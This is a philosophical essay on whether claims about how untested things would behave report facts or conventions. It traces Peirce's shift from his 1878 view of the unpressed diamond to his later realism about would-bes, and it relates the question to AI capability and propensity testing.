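# Whether claims about how an untested system would behave report facts or conventions

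## What it is to say how an untested thing would behave

People often describe a thing by how it would behave in circumstances that have not arisen. A jeweller calls a diamond hard although nobody has tried to scratch it. An engineer at an AI company says that a model, the trained program behind a chatbot, could find a flaw in a bank's software, although nobody has set it that task. Other people act on these claims when they buy the diamond or keep the model off the internet.

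Philosophers have disagreed about such claims for about a century and a half. Some hold that the claim about the diamond is true or false in the same way as a claim about its weight. Others consider it a choice about how to speak or a rule about what to expect of diamonds. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who founded pragmatism, defended opposite answers at different times in his life. The question now comes up in AI as well, because developers and governments decide what to do with a model based partly on what it could do, and nobody can test a model on everything.

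### The basic terms

Hardness is a disposition, a property that people ascribe to a thing by saying how it would behave in certain circumstances. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, illustrates this with a fragile glass. Fragility is the disposition, shattering is its manifestation, and striking is the circumstance that causes the shattering, which philosophers usually call the stimulus. A chatbot that would apologise whenever a user complained also has a disposition. The complaint is the stimulus and the apology is the manifestation.

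A glass can be fragile even if it spends its whole existence on a shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes that nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions, so objects can differ in merely possible behaviour, which is mysterious. An earlier edition of the entry gives triangularity, which is less puzzling, as a clear case of a "categorical" property. On the traditional distinction it reports, calling a vase fragile commits the speaker to a claim about what would happen if someone dropped it, while calling a tile triangular involves no such commitment.

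A claim about how an untested thing would behave is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen, or would have happened, in circumstances that do not arise. An example is "If the testers had given the model a search engine, it would have answered the question." On the simplest account of dispositions, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C exactly when it would do M if C came about. This account is close but not perfect, because a fragile glass packed in foam seems to stay fragile even though a knock would not break it.

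Elementary logic has a weaker "if", the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. Read that way, "if this brick goes into water, it dissolves" and "if this brick goes into water, it does not dissolve" are both true of any brick that never goes into water. "If anyone asks this model to break into a bank, it succeeds" is also true of any model that nobody asks, including one that can only sort photographs. The jeweller plainly means more than this. The whole dispute could be framed as being about what, if anything, "would" adds to the material conditional.

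Some philosophers doubt that a disposition needs a stimulus. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes that the manifestation alone identifies the disposition, so a fragile vase is one that can break easily, whatever might break it. She replaces the standard account's "would if" with "can", which is also the usual word in claims about AI models.

An AI system's capability is what it can do, as opposed to what it usually does. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email even though it refuses nearly every request for one. But a claim about what a model can do may still be a claim about what it would do under some condition. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

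Propensity is the word for what a system tends to do when several behaviours are open to it. A driver whose car can reach 200 kilometres an hour may have a settled tendency to stay under the limit. Among the AI propensities for which researchers have written scoring rubrics, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) mentions risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of holding forth on matters beyond one's knowledge. (Philosophers of probability use the same word for a physical tendency that a probability measures, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six.)

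Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats them as the two separate targets of AI testing. More skill at arithmetic does not normally make someone worse at sums, but a propensity such as an investor's caution can be too strong or too weak for a task, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) assigns each task a range of suitable propensity levels. The same paper criticizes existing tests for often conflating capability with propensity. A model that fails to produce something harmful may lack the skill or be reluctant, and the score alone does not show which.

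Elicitation means bringing out a capability in a test. A doctor who taps a knee and gets no reflex may ask the patient to hook the fingers of both hands together and pull, then tap again, and often the knee jerks. For an AI model, the equivalents are better prompts, more computing time, access to tools, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which the European Union offers to companies that build general-purpose AI, lists all of these. It also defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities and thereby allows an accurate measurement of the range it can likely attain. This is an unusual sort of measurement because it changes the model to find out how capable it could become, rather than how capable it already was.

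### Three senses of "untested"

Nobody has scratched the jeweller's diamond, but people have scratched many others with the same chemistry and crystal structure, so it is untested only in a mild sense. The evidence about an untested AI model can be stronger than the jeweller's or much weaker. A company may run thousands of copies of one model that share every parameter, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so on their view a fresh copy is the same model, and a test on one copy is a test of them all.

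A new model in the same product line has different parameters from its predecessor, and it is debatable how far the two are of one kind. Under the European code, a company may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on some light benchmarks (within a negligible margin), and the company knows of no difference between the two that would materially raise the risk. The company may then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise calls for. It is relying partly on findings about one model to make a claim about another.

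Sometimes nobody has tested any system of the relevant kind in the circumstances in question. Engineers know a great deal about steel but may have no test of a particular steel at a pressure that no laboratory has reached. AI models are usually in this position, because the circumstances include every possible wording of a request and every combination of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. The makers of those systems had presumably tested them with other inputs. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, concludes from cases where a model fails without tools and then succeeds with them that a capability claim is about only one testing configuration if it leaves out how the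 testers elicited the behaviour.

In the last sense, an untested thing is one that can no longer be tested. Nobody can scratch a diamond after it has burned to carbon dioxide, and nobody can run a model after a company has deleted every copy of its parameters. Speakers then have to switch from "would" to "would have", and no future test of that object can confirm or refute what they say. The burned diamond still belonged to a thoroughly tested kind, so people have plenty of evidence about how it would have behaved. A model of a new design, deleted before anyone used it, would be untested in all three senses.

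### Fact, convention and rule

The parties to the dispute can agree on the result of every test anyone has run, on the crystal structure of the stone or the parameters of the model, and on how people ordinarily use the words. They disagree about whether, once all of that is agreed, there is anything left to get right or wrong about how the untested thing would behave.

Suppose a company deletes a model before anyone has asked it to find flaws in software. One group of engineers says the model was able to find them. Another group calls any model unable until it has shown the ability, so it says this one was unable. The two groups agree about every model that anyone has tried on the task and disagree only about models that nobody has tried. According to realism about untested behaviour, the claim that the model was able reports a fact, which makes it true or false however the engineers choose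 to speak, and one group is mistaken about the model. If the claim is conventional, neither group is mistaken, and the engineers can argue only about language, such as which way of speaking is more convenient.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce counted a thing as real if its features don't depend on what anyone believes about them, which is a useful way to understand "fact" here. But in the same essay he treated the hardness of a diamond that nobody ever touches as a matter of how best to arrange the facts.

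Conventionalism claims that even after speakers have agreed how to apply a word to everything they test, nothing in the world determines how to apply it to what they never test. This is a stronger claim than that the truth of a sentence depends on what its words conventionally mean, which holds for every sentence. If English speakers swapped the words "hard" and "soft", the sentence "diamonds are soft" would become true, and nobody would think this showed anything about diamonds. A convention also need not be arbitrary. Peirce's own example is the geometers' rule for adding one path to another by laying them end to end. Geometers choose to call the result a sum, and they have a good reason to, because the same rule then works for velocities and accelerations.

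People also choose which question to ask, and that choice is compatible with realism about the answer. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester has to pick some vases and decide what counts as a correct judgement, and a different selection might give a different result. Fragility raises a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses whether the relevant stimulus is only striking or also twisting and shaking, and whether a house of cards that collapses has shown fragility at all.

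AI research has a current example of this. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability "latent" if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs. It calls a capability "absent" if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The European code, however, counts fine-tuning as a means of elicitation. If a model succeeds at a task only after some fine-tuning, one evaluator might therefore say that it had the ability all along, and another that the training created it. Much of that disagreement goes away once both specify whether they mean success by prompting alone or success after a given number of further training examples. But suppose that they have specified this precisely, and that somebody deleted the model before it was fine-tuned. The realist and the conventionalist would still disagree about the claim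 that it would have succeeded, and specifying the test more precisely would not resolve their disagreement.

On a third view, the claim expresses a rule for inference and does not report anything. Such a rule licenses a step from some beliefs to another, for example from "this is a diamond" and "someone is drawing a steel knife across it" to "the knife will leave no scratch". People can follow or ignore the rule, and it can guide them well or badly, but it is not true or false. On this view, the jeweller who calls the untouched diamond hard is passing on a rule about what to expect if someone tries to scratch it. The engineer who says that a model can write malware is doing the same for colleagues who are thinking of switching off its filters.

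Unlike a conventional description, a rule for inference is used to make predictions. Two conflicting rules will sooner or later give conflicting predictions if anyone gets to apply them, whereas two different descriptions of the deleted model can agree about everything that ever happens. But nobody will ever get to apply the rules to a diamond that has already burned. Anyone who holds the rule account must also say whether a rule about diamonds could keep working so well without some fact about diamonds that makes it work.

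### Whether there is a fact and whether anyone can know it

Whether a claim reports a fact or a convention is a separate question from whether anyone can find out if it is true. There can be a fact that nobody is able to discover. If a woman writes a letter, shows it to nobody and burns it, the letter contained a definite number of words, even though no one will ever know how many. People can also be certain of something that depends on our choices, such as that there are a hundred centimetres in a metre, which is true because somebody stipulated it.

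Reports on AI models mostly describe the state of the evidence. When developers warn that they cannot rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, as the Singapore Consensus notes several have, they are describing how far their tests reach. The same document observes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment can only serve as a lower bound on the worst harm possible. The phrase "lower bound" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because it assumes that the model has a worst possible behaviour, whether or not anyone ever brings it out. A realist will accept that assumption, while a conventionalist could keep the phrase but would probably reinterpret it as a forecast of what further testing will find.

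Without a test, we also know less about a model than about a diamond. Chemists can tell a good deal about an unscratched diamond from its crystal structure. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* maintains that practically all useful assessments of AI look at behaviour, because researchers do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to judge their safety from them. If so, researchers know little about how a model behaves beyond what they have tested. Claims about its untested behaviour are therefore riskier, but this does not settle whether they are true or false.

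Some philosophers do tie whether there is a fact to whether anyone could find it out. Peirce held that the real is the object of the opinion on which all investigators would agree if they carried their inquiries far enough, and he thought it unphilosophical to suppose that such inquiry would fail to answer any clear question. But he also held that the real does not depend on what any finite number of people happen to believe. "Nobody can find out" can mean either that the evidence is missing today or that no inquiry, however long, would produce any. On a view like Peirce's, only the second could count against there being a fact.

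## Peirce in 1878: the hardness of an untested diamond as a way of arranging facts

In January 1878 Peirce published "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" in *Popular Science Monthly*. He wanted a method for finding out what a word means, and hoped it would expose disputes in which the two sides differ only in their words. After stating the method, he first applied it to the word "hard", which he considered the simplest possible example.

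### The pragmatic maxim

The logic books of the time distinguished two grades of clearness in an idea. People reach the first when they can recognise a thing, and the second when they can also define it. Peirce added a third, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* illustrates with vinegar. Someone with the first grade can pick out the bottle, and someone with the second can also define vinegar as diluted acetic acid. Someone with the third also knows what to expect of it, for example that it will turn litmus paper red.

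Peirce's rule for reaching the third grade of clearness, the pragmatic maxim, is to consider which effects we think a thing has "that might conceivably have practical bearings." Our idea of those effects is then "the whole of our conception of the object."

He derived this rule from a theory of belief. The theory holds that to believe something is to have a habit of acting in a certain way, and that beliefs that produce the same habit are the same belief. Something we perceive sets off each action, and each action aims at a result we can perceive. Peirce concluded that any real difference in meaning must come down to a difference in what we could perceive. Catholics and Protestants, for example, argue over whether communion wine is literally blood. Peirce thought that if they expect it to look, taste and behave in the same way, they are foolish to suppose that they disagree.

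Girel (2017), in *Pragmatic clarifications and dispositions in Peirce's How to Make our Ideas Clear*, points out that this reasoning leaves little of action, because Peirce ends up treating "practical" effects as perceptible ones. Peirce's account of hardness fits that reading. A thing is hard if many other substances will not scratch it, and it makes no difference whether a mineralogist tries to scratch it or another rock rolls against it.

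### The diamond in the cotton

Peirce imagines a diamond that crystallises inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up. He asks whether it would be false to say that this diamond was soft.

Peirce admits that the question seems foolish anywhere except in logic, and then widens it to ask what stops us from saying that all hard bodies are perfectly soft until something touches them, and that their hardness then increases with the pressure. He answers that there would be "no falsity in such modes of speech". People who talked like this would use "hard" and "soft" differently from us, but he thinks the words would keep their meanings. These speakers would get no fact wrong and would only be arranging the facts in an "exceedingly maladroit" way. He concludes that what would occur in circumstances that do not arise is not a question of fact, but "only of the most perspicuous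 arrangement" of facts.

Peirce thinks calling the untested diamond hard arranges the facts less clumsily than calling it soft, but he denies that someone who calls it soft has made a mistake about the stone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes a little too far when it describes him as unwilling to say that the diamond is hard. Legg and Misak are closer in *Charles Sanders Peirce on Necessity*, where they say that on this view there is no truth of the matter about that diamond's hardness.

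His argument seems to run as follows:

1. The effects we conceive hard things to have, chiefly that other substances will not scratch them, are all that we mean by calling a thing hard.
2. A diamond that nothing ever touches has no such effects.
3. So there is no fact about that diamond for "it was hard" to get right or for "it was soft" to get wrong, and choosing between them is choosing how to speak.

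Scholars disagree about the first premise. Some, including Misak in other work, take the maxim only as a way of spelling out what an inquirer should expect if a claim is true. On that reading the premise fails, because the diamond's hardness could be distinct from the scratching we use to detect it. Klemick, in *Constitution, Causation, and the Final Opinion*, thinks this reading is mistaken, because Peirce dismissed much metaphysics as meaningless for having no practical bearings, and he was entitled to do so only if a claim's effects make up its meaning. Klemick seems right about the 1878 essay, where Peirce wrote that our conception of an object's effects is "the whole of our conception" of the object.

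The second premise is more doubtful, because it is true only if an "effect" must actually happen at some time. Peirce did write that way in 1878. He said that other substances *will* not scratch a hard thing, rather than *would* not, and if the stone burns before anyone tries to scratch it, there is no test for "will" to describe. But his maxim is about effects that we conceive and that might "conceivably" matter in practice. Anyone can conceive of a knife crossing the diamond in the cotton, and will imagine one result if they assume the stone is hard and another if they assume it is soft.

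Peirce makes the difficulty worse just before the maxim, where he says that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act even in circumstances that "might possibly occur, no matter how improbable they may be." A woman who believes that the stone in the cushion is hard is ready to cut glass with it if it ever comes out, while her brother, who believes it is soft, is not. By Peirce's own test they hold different beliefs, even if the cushion burns tonight and the stone is never tested. He reached his verdict by moving from the effects we can conceive to the effects that will occur, a step he later called a "grievous error".

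Peirce could have replied that two beliefs may differ in meaning even if no fact makes either true. His view of possibility at the time would have helped him. According to *Peirce's Modal Shift* (2007), he for many years defined "possible" and "necessary" by states of information. On this account, Legg and Misak explain, something is possible if it is consistent with what some person knows, and necessary if that person's knowledge contains it. "A knife could have tested the diamond" would then be a remark about somebody's knowledge, and would not attribute to the stone an unrealised possibility that might make a claim about its hardness true.

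The example also does not establish the general conclusion. People who say that hard bodies are soft until touched still expect the diamond to harden under the knife and come away unmarked. They agree with us about what would happen and disagree only about whether to call the diamond "hard" beforehand. So the example shows at most that we could reserve "hard" for things under pressure, not that we could just as harmlessly say the knife would have scratched this diamond.

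### Free will, force and gems on the sea floor

Peirce did apply the stronger claim to free will. A man has done something shameful and asks whether he could have resisted the temptation. If he wants to know whether to blame himself, it is "perfectly true" that he would have done otherwise if he had willed to. If he is interested in how temptation works, it is "equally true" that a strong enough temptation, once it has begun to work, produces its effect however much he struggles. Peirce saw no harm in the apparent conflict. The man did not resist, so the supposition that he did is false, and Peirce had no objection to contradictory results from a false supposition. He compared this with *reductio ad absurdum*, the method of proving a hypothesis false by deriving a contradiction from it. (He did not think that the two sides in the wider free-will debate were equally right. One of them, he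 said, denies important facts.)

The comparison with *reductio* is weaker than it looks. A mathematician keeps the axioms fixed and shows that the hypothesis contradicts them. When we suppose that the man resisted, we have to give up something that happened, and we can choose what. To decide about blame, we keep the link between his will and his actions and ignore the strength of the temptation, whereas to study temptation, we keep its strength. "Arrangement" therefore has a fairly clear sense here, which is that our question determines which facts we keep. But once those facts are specified, the answer may no longer be a matter of choice. The diamond seems to offer less of a choice than the temptation does, because it is hard to think of an ordinary question that would lead us to keep what we know about diamonds and still conclude that a fingernail would have scratched this one.

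Peirce rejected the idea that force is a hidden entity. When a recent book on mechanics stated that we understand the effects of force but not what force itself is, he called this a self-contradiction, since we use the idea of force only to account for changes of motion. He thought the choice between saying that a force is an acceleration and saying that it causes one was a matter of idiom, like the difference between "it is cold" and the French *il fait froid*. By the same reasoning, hardness is not a separate thing inside the diamond behind its resistance to scratching.

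Peirce still thought that the idea of force embodies one "grand fact". A physicist can break up a body's change of motion into components in an immense variety of ways, but if the physicist does it in the appropriate way, each component is exactly what a law of nature prescribes for bodies in those positions. The physicist chooses how to break up the motion, but does not choose whether the components then obey a law. Peirce stated this law only for the positions that bodies "actually have at the moment", which leaves out positions that bodies never occupy, just as his treatment of hardness leaves out the diamond that nobody presses.

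Near the end of the essay, Peirce discusses things that may never be found, such as the gems in Thomas Gray's poem that lie unseen in ocean caves. He concedes that it probably makes no difference whether we call a stone on the dark sea floor brilliant, "remembering always that that stone may be fished up tomorrow." This proviso separates the stone from the burned diamond, which nobody can ever test. It also has the odd consequence that, if there is a fact about the stone's brilliance only when light eventually falls on it, whether there is such a fact tonight depends on whether the stone is later brought into the light.

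Peirce says that even the existence of gems on the sea floor, like the hardness of the unpressed diamond, concerns "much more the arrangement of our language" than the meaning of our ideas. But existence is not a disposition, and the remark fits badly with his own definition of the real as independent of anyone's opinion. A conventionalist about hardness can consistently hold that the gem's existence is a fact.

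### The drafts of 1872

About six years earlier, Peirce had drafted several of these examples for a book on logic that he never finished. Girel quotes a passage in which Peirce calls a diamond "really hard" and says it has this quality "all the time". Peirce then asks what the hardness consists in, and answers that it is nothing except that rock crystal will not scratch the diamond.

Peirce states the tension more plainly in manuscript material from his projected "Logic of 1873". We say that the stone has been hard "since it began to be a diamond", yet until another stone rubs against it, "no fact, no event, nothing whatever" makes it different from softer things. An inkstand is heavy the whole time it rests on the table, though perhaps nobody will ever take the table away. A man knows a foreign language even when its words are absent from his mind, and he may even have faculties that he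 never has occasion to use.

According to Girel, Peirce used these examples in an argument about reality. Peirce wanted to say that the existence of real things depends on the fact that inquirers will eventually agree in believing in them, although the things existed before the belief and caused it. He used hardness to make this paradoxical-sounding claim seem familiar, since hardness is a present quality that also seems to consist in a future event. For this comparison, he needed the diamond to be hard all along.

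Girel sees only minor changes between the drafts and the essay in how Peirce explains such words, and the texts support him on that narrow point. But the two halves of the draft are hard to reconcile. If nothing distinguishes the untouched diamond from something soft, it is unclear what it could mean for the diamond to have a quality "all the time." The essay's talk of arrangement can be read as Peirce's attempt to resolve this difficulty, because it makes "hard all the time" merely the most convenient way to speak.

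### What makes one arrangement better than another

Peirce already thought that a way of speaking could be correct and useful without being the deepest account of a matter. In the drafts, he says that the belief that outside things cause our observations "involves no error and is convenient for certain purposes", but that it may still be the wrong point of view for understanding the matter philosophically.

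Klemick finds a similar thought in a book review of 1871. Peirce thinks there that we add nothing by saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a soporific power. A power is only a regularity in future events that we include beforehand in our conception of the thing. On this view, calling a diamond hard is something like recording in advance how it will behave when tested. The burned diamond is never tested, and we call it hard only because one rule for all diamonds is simpler than a rule with exceptions.

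The rule's usefulness still needs explaining. People who call everything soft until something touches it still have to choose a stone for cutting glass. They need to know which soft things harden under the knife, as diamonds do, and which stay soft, like wax. They will want a pair of words for this, and those words will divide untouched things exactly where our "hard" and "soft" do. These speakers would find it hard to work without marking a difference between untested things, though Peirce said that there is "absolutely no difference" between hard and soft things before a test.

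Peirce could answer that the diamonds people have tested resisted scratching and the wax gave way, and that this regularity is a fact which is enough to explain why the arrangement is convenient. On this view, we include the untested stones for simplicity. But jewellers sort their stones before they know which will go to the cutter and which will be lost in a fire, so the sorting is useful only if it is right about whichever stone they pick up. Fires and cotton cushions have nothing to do with how a diamond resists a knife, so it would be a strange coincidence if the regularity held only for the diamonds somebody happened to test.

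This is not a proof, because a conventionalist can accept the regularity among tested stones and decline to look for anything that explains it, much as Peirce, as Klemick reads him, denies that powers explain what things do. But that leaves unexplained why the convention works for each new stone people test. Peirce explained why the geometers' convention for adding paths is a good one, but he gave no such explanation for calling the untouched diamond hard.

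## Peirce after 1900: what would happen as part of reality

Peirce returned to the burned diamond in 1905 and took back what he had said about it. By then William James and others were using "pragmatism" for doctrines that Peirce did not share, so in *What Pragmatism Is* (Peirce, 1905) he renamed his own version "pragmaticism", a word he thought "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers". *Kidnapping an ugly child* (Williams, 2018) describes the doctrines that Peirce used to set pragmaticism apart. One of them, realism about general things such as laws and possibilities, does not fit with what he had said about the diamond in 1878.

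### What Peirce retracted

In a 1905 letter to the Italian pragmatist Mario Calderoni, Peirce wrote that he had gone "too far in the direction of nominalism" when he treated the hardness of an unpressed diamond as a question of convenient speech. His correction, quoted by Mayorga (2005) in the journal of the Charles S. Peirce Society, was that "experiment will prove that the diamond is hard, as a positive fact." He then restated this as the real fact that the diamond would resist pressure. Only the version with "would" covers the case he had got wrong, because no experiment will prove anything about a diamond that has already burned.

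Nominalism is the view that only individual things and events are real, and that a general word such as "hard" merely groups them. Scholastic realism, which Peirce took from Duns Scotus and other medieval philosophers, is the view that some general things, such as laws and kinds, are real whatever anyone thinks about them. Peirce called his new position "extreme" scholastic realism. Mayorga explains that Peirce now included what would happen in the real, whereas Scotus had limited it to what did happen.

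Peirce explained his mistake in a manuscript that Legg and Misak quote: "I thought that what would be could be resolved into what will be". He said he had overlooked that the future is always "more or less general". He doesn't explain this further, but a belief about a glass-cutter's diamond shows what he may have meant. Someone who believes that the diamond will cut glass believes this of any pane, on any day, at a great many angles, which is far more cases than will ever occur. A complete list of the cuts that do occur would therefore leave out most of what the person believes.

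He was less frank in print. "Issues of Pragmaticism", the second of his 1905 essays, suggests that he glossed over the point in the 1878 article because it was unsuited to a popular audience, "or perhaps the writer wavered in his own mind". The second explanation is easier to believe, since his drafts from around 1872 already contain statements on both sides.

### The argument from law and kind

In "Issues of Pragmaticism", Peirce still agrees that whether to call the burned diamond hard is a question of nomenclature, but he objects to his earlier claim that it is "merely" one. He argues that to name things is to classify them, and that a classification can be true or false, depending on whether the general things it refers to are real or invented.

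A conventionalist can accept most of this and reply that no real class determines how to classify the untested things. Peirce therefore needs a reason to think that the burned diamond belonged to a real class. He gives one a few paragraphs later, when he retells the story in more detail. Somebody has sent for a crystal of corundum, a very hard mineral, to test the diamond, but the fire destroys the diamond before the corundum arrives.

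Peirce concedes that no observable event settled whether this diamond was hard. But a chemist could have established without pressing on it that, among other things, it was a dense crystal of pure carbon that would not dissolve and that bent light strongly. Chemists believed that hardness was inseparable from some of these properties. Even if they were wrong, Peirce argues, the hardness of all other diamonds points to some real relation among diamonds, without which a piece of carbon would not be a diamond. He thinks it is a gross misuse of the word "real" to say that a late delivery kept this diamond's hardness from being real.

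So Peirce has two grounds for calling the burned diamond hard: a law that ties hardness to properties the stone did have, and its membership of a kind. Both depend on a premise that is easy to miss, which is that people have already tested other diamonds. If nobody had, chemists could not have learned that hardness goes with those other properties, and Peirce could not have appealed to the hardness of the other diamonds. For the first crystal of an entirely new substance, the argument from kind gives no help, and the argument from law helps only if laws learned from other substances carry over. (It is far from obvious that a new AI model has tested relatives in the way a diamond does.)

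The tests are evidence for the relation among diamonds and do not create it. A realist can say that the first crystal of a new substance was either hard or not hard before anyone had tested anything like it. Peirce's argument doesn't establish this, because it starts from what people already know about a familiar kind of substance.

Peirce set out what such evidence requires in a letter from about 1910, printed in the volume of his collected papers called *Reviews, Correspondence, and Bibliography*. Induction, he writes, "infers a would-be from actual singulars". A would-be is a general tendency to behave in a certain way if circumstances arose. To learn whether diamonds are hard, for example, the inquirer must choose the sample because its members are diamonds, without letting their hardness influence the choice. If all the members of a class are alike in the relevant respect, any sample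 will be representative, which is presumably why we can learn so much about diamonds by scratching a few.

Other would-bes are much less secure. Peirce notes that every past generation has died, but he considers it a very weak inference that people always would die even if there were no accidents. The record of deaths is uniform, but it comes from a world with accidents. The amount of evidence therefore matters less than whether it comes from circumstances like the ones supposed. Trying to scratch a diamond with corundum, by contrast, is ordinary and well tested.

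An opponent can grant that the tested diamonds share a real relation and still refuse to extend it to the burned one, saying that the burned stone was no different from the others but that our word "hard" has no application to it. Whether the word applies would then depend on the corundum's late delivery, which did nothing to the stone. Someone could adopt a language like that, but it would be odd to defend it as a description of stones, since it would partly describe the movements of corundum.

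### Possibility as something real

Anyone who says the diamond would have resisted corundum supposes that corundum could have reached it. On Peirce's older account, that "could" referred only to what somebody knew. Legg and Misak report that in 1893 he distinguished several kinds of possibility by imagining people who know different things. One knows every law and particular fact that now exists, and all their consequences. Another knows all the laws of nature but no particular facts.

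The second imaginary person, who knows only the laws of nature, would count the test of the diamond as possible, because no law forbids corundum from reaching it. "It would have resisted" could then mean that the laws, together with the supposition of a test, imply resistance. This reading requires laws that cover tests that never take place. A nominalist who thinks that a law just summarises actual events does not have such laws, so the disagreement about the diamond becomes a disagreement about laws.

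From about 1896 Peirce moved away from the view that possibility depends on information, the change that Robert Lane's title *Peirce's Modal Shift* refers to. He now thought that ignorance does not make anything possible. In 1902 he wrote that we fail to know certain things to be false "because they are, more or less clearly, seen to be possible", and not the other way round.

Peirce took his example from mathematics, asking whether two collections could be so large that neither could be mapped into the other. If the laws of logic reveal no contradiction in the idea, a person who knows only those laws has to count it as possible. Peirce came to think that it might still be impossible. He eventually decided that nobody could prove the answer and that one could only "see" it by inspecting a world of ideas.

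In a manuscript, Peirce called real possibility "the great step that was needed to render pragmaticism an intelligible doctrine". Legg and Misak explain that he needed it because the pragmatic maxim turns a word's meaning into a set of conditionals, which must be about what would happen if they are to apply to a diamond that is never tested. If possibility is real, the corundum could have arrived in time to test the diamond, regardless of what anybody knew.

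Legg and Misak also hold, less convincingly, that the modal shift explains how we can know would-bes. A mathematician may learn about collections by inspecting ideas, but nobody learned that diamonds resist steel that way. Peirce's account of induction explains this knowledge better, since it starts from the stones people have scratched. Real possibility gives the induction something to be about beyond the tests that actually take place.

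Peirce believed in would-bes, but he held that "it would be X" and "it would be not-X" may both be false, so his belief did not commit him to an answer for every question about untested things. A fair coin that nobody tosses is a natural example, because it seems wrong to say either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails. By contrast, if all we can truly say is that something *can* be X, then it can also be not-X. He thought one could prove that the universe contains both would-bes and can-bes.

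### The would-be of a die

The same change shows up in Peirce's writing on probability. As a young man he reviewed *The Logic of Chance* by the English logician John Venn, who took a probability to be the number of events of one sort divided by the number in the whole collection. Peirce called this the "nominalistic" view and judged the arguments for it "overwhelming".

In *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, Peirce rejected a similar definition of his own. *The Doctrine of Chances*, written a generation earlier, had defined a probability as the number of times an event occurs divided by the number of occasions for it. He now called this "manifestly wrong". He could not know how many times anyone would throw a given die, and he might throw it once and then dissolve it in nitric acid. If that one throw came up six, the old definition would make the probability of a six equal to 1. He concluded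 that probability is the ratio that there *would* be in the long run, whether or not the throws stop. The dissolved die raises the same problem as the burned diamond.

His letter of about 1910 works this out for the claim that a certain die has a probability of 1/3 of turning up a three or a six. The claim means that the die, in its present state of wear, has a certain habit. This habit is a would-be, and it "does not consist in actualities or single events in any multitude finite or infinite". To say what the habit is, Peirce describes what would happen if someone threw the die endlessly and it never wore down:

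1. Keep one tally of the throws that come up three or six (the hits) and another of all the rest (the misses).
2. After every throw, divide the number of misses by the number of hits.
3. Note each time this quotient reaches or crosses a given value. If the tallies go from 21 misses and 10 hits to 21 misses and 11 hits, for example, the quotient falls from 2.1 to about 1.91 and so crosses 2.

The quotient would wander irregularly. For any value it reached other than 2, there would be a last time it touched or crossed that value, although nobody could know then that it was the last. It would keep touching or crossing 2 forever. This is what Peirce means by odds of 2 to 1 against a three or a six. Nobody can throw a die endlessly, but he replies that this is only physically impossible and that nothing in logic prevents us from supposing it.

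Peirce's reply doesn't address the logical possibility that a fair die could also come up six on every throw for ever. In modern probability theory, the pattern he describes has a probability of 1, but that doesn't mean every possible endless series must show it. His "would" therefore seems to rely on the idea of chance that he is using it to define. The endless series works better as evidence, and Peirce himself calls such a series the best evidence of a would-be that we could have when we are "not behind the scenes". He also denies in the *Notes* that an endless series of acts *is* a would-be.

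If a tendency is distinct from the run of results, it may also be distinct from the probability we use to describe those results. Mauricio Suárez draws this distinction in *Propensities and pragmatism* (2013). He rejects the "identity thesis" that propensities, meaning physical tendencies like the die's, are probabilities. He thinks this thesis makes the theories descended from Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability untenable, and he urges a return to Peirce.

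Suárez's main reason is an objection known as Humphreys' paradox. Suppose that a machine has a tendency to produce one faulty light bulb in fifty. Given the figures for the other machines in the factory, we can also calculate the probability that a faulty bulb came from this machine. But the bulb has no tendency to have come from one machine or another, since its origin was settled when it was made. If such tendencies, or propensities, were probabilities, the bulb would need a backward tendency to match the calculated probability. On Suárez's account, the machine's tendency explains how often faulty bulbs turn up but is not itself a probability, so no backward tendency is needed.

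Suárez describes his theory as a reconstruction of Peirce's, and Peirce's account does need some reconstruction to fit it. Peirce says that to state the probability is to state the die's habit, which sounds close to the identity thesis. But a die with a probability of 1/3 of landing on a three or a six presumably also has a probability of 1/2 of landing on an even number, and it has both because of the same shape and distribution of weight. It is natural to think that a single tendency underlies all these probabilities and is not identical to any of them.

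### A would-be that never shows itself

Peirce's 1905 wording of the pragmatic maxim allows claims about a hardness that is never tested, even though he meant the maxim to rid philosophy of claims that make no practical difference, and these seem to be among them. The wording places a concept's meaning in all the "conceivable experimental phenomena" that affirming or denying it could imply, and anyone can conceive of the corundum arriving in time. "Issues of Pragmaticism" adds that the question is whether it would have been wise to adopt a plan whose success depended on the diamond's resisting a scratch, rather than what did happen. A glazier's plan to cut a window with the stone the next morning was sound, even though the fire prevented it.

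The maxim still excludes the dispute over communion wine, because the two sides expect the same result from every conceivable test. The diamond, by contrast, was never tested with corundum, but its hardness would have shown if it had been.

In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce also says, less helpfully, that an experimentalist takes an assertion to mean that if a prescription for an experiment "ever can be and ever is carried out in act", a certain experience will result. Nobody ever carries out the experiment on the burned diamond, so on a strict reading this formula leads back to his 1878 verdict. For his retraction to work, the formula needs "would" instead of "will".

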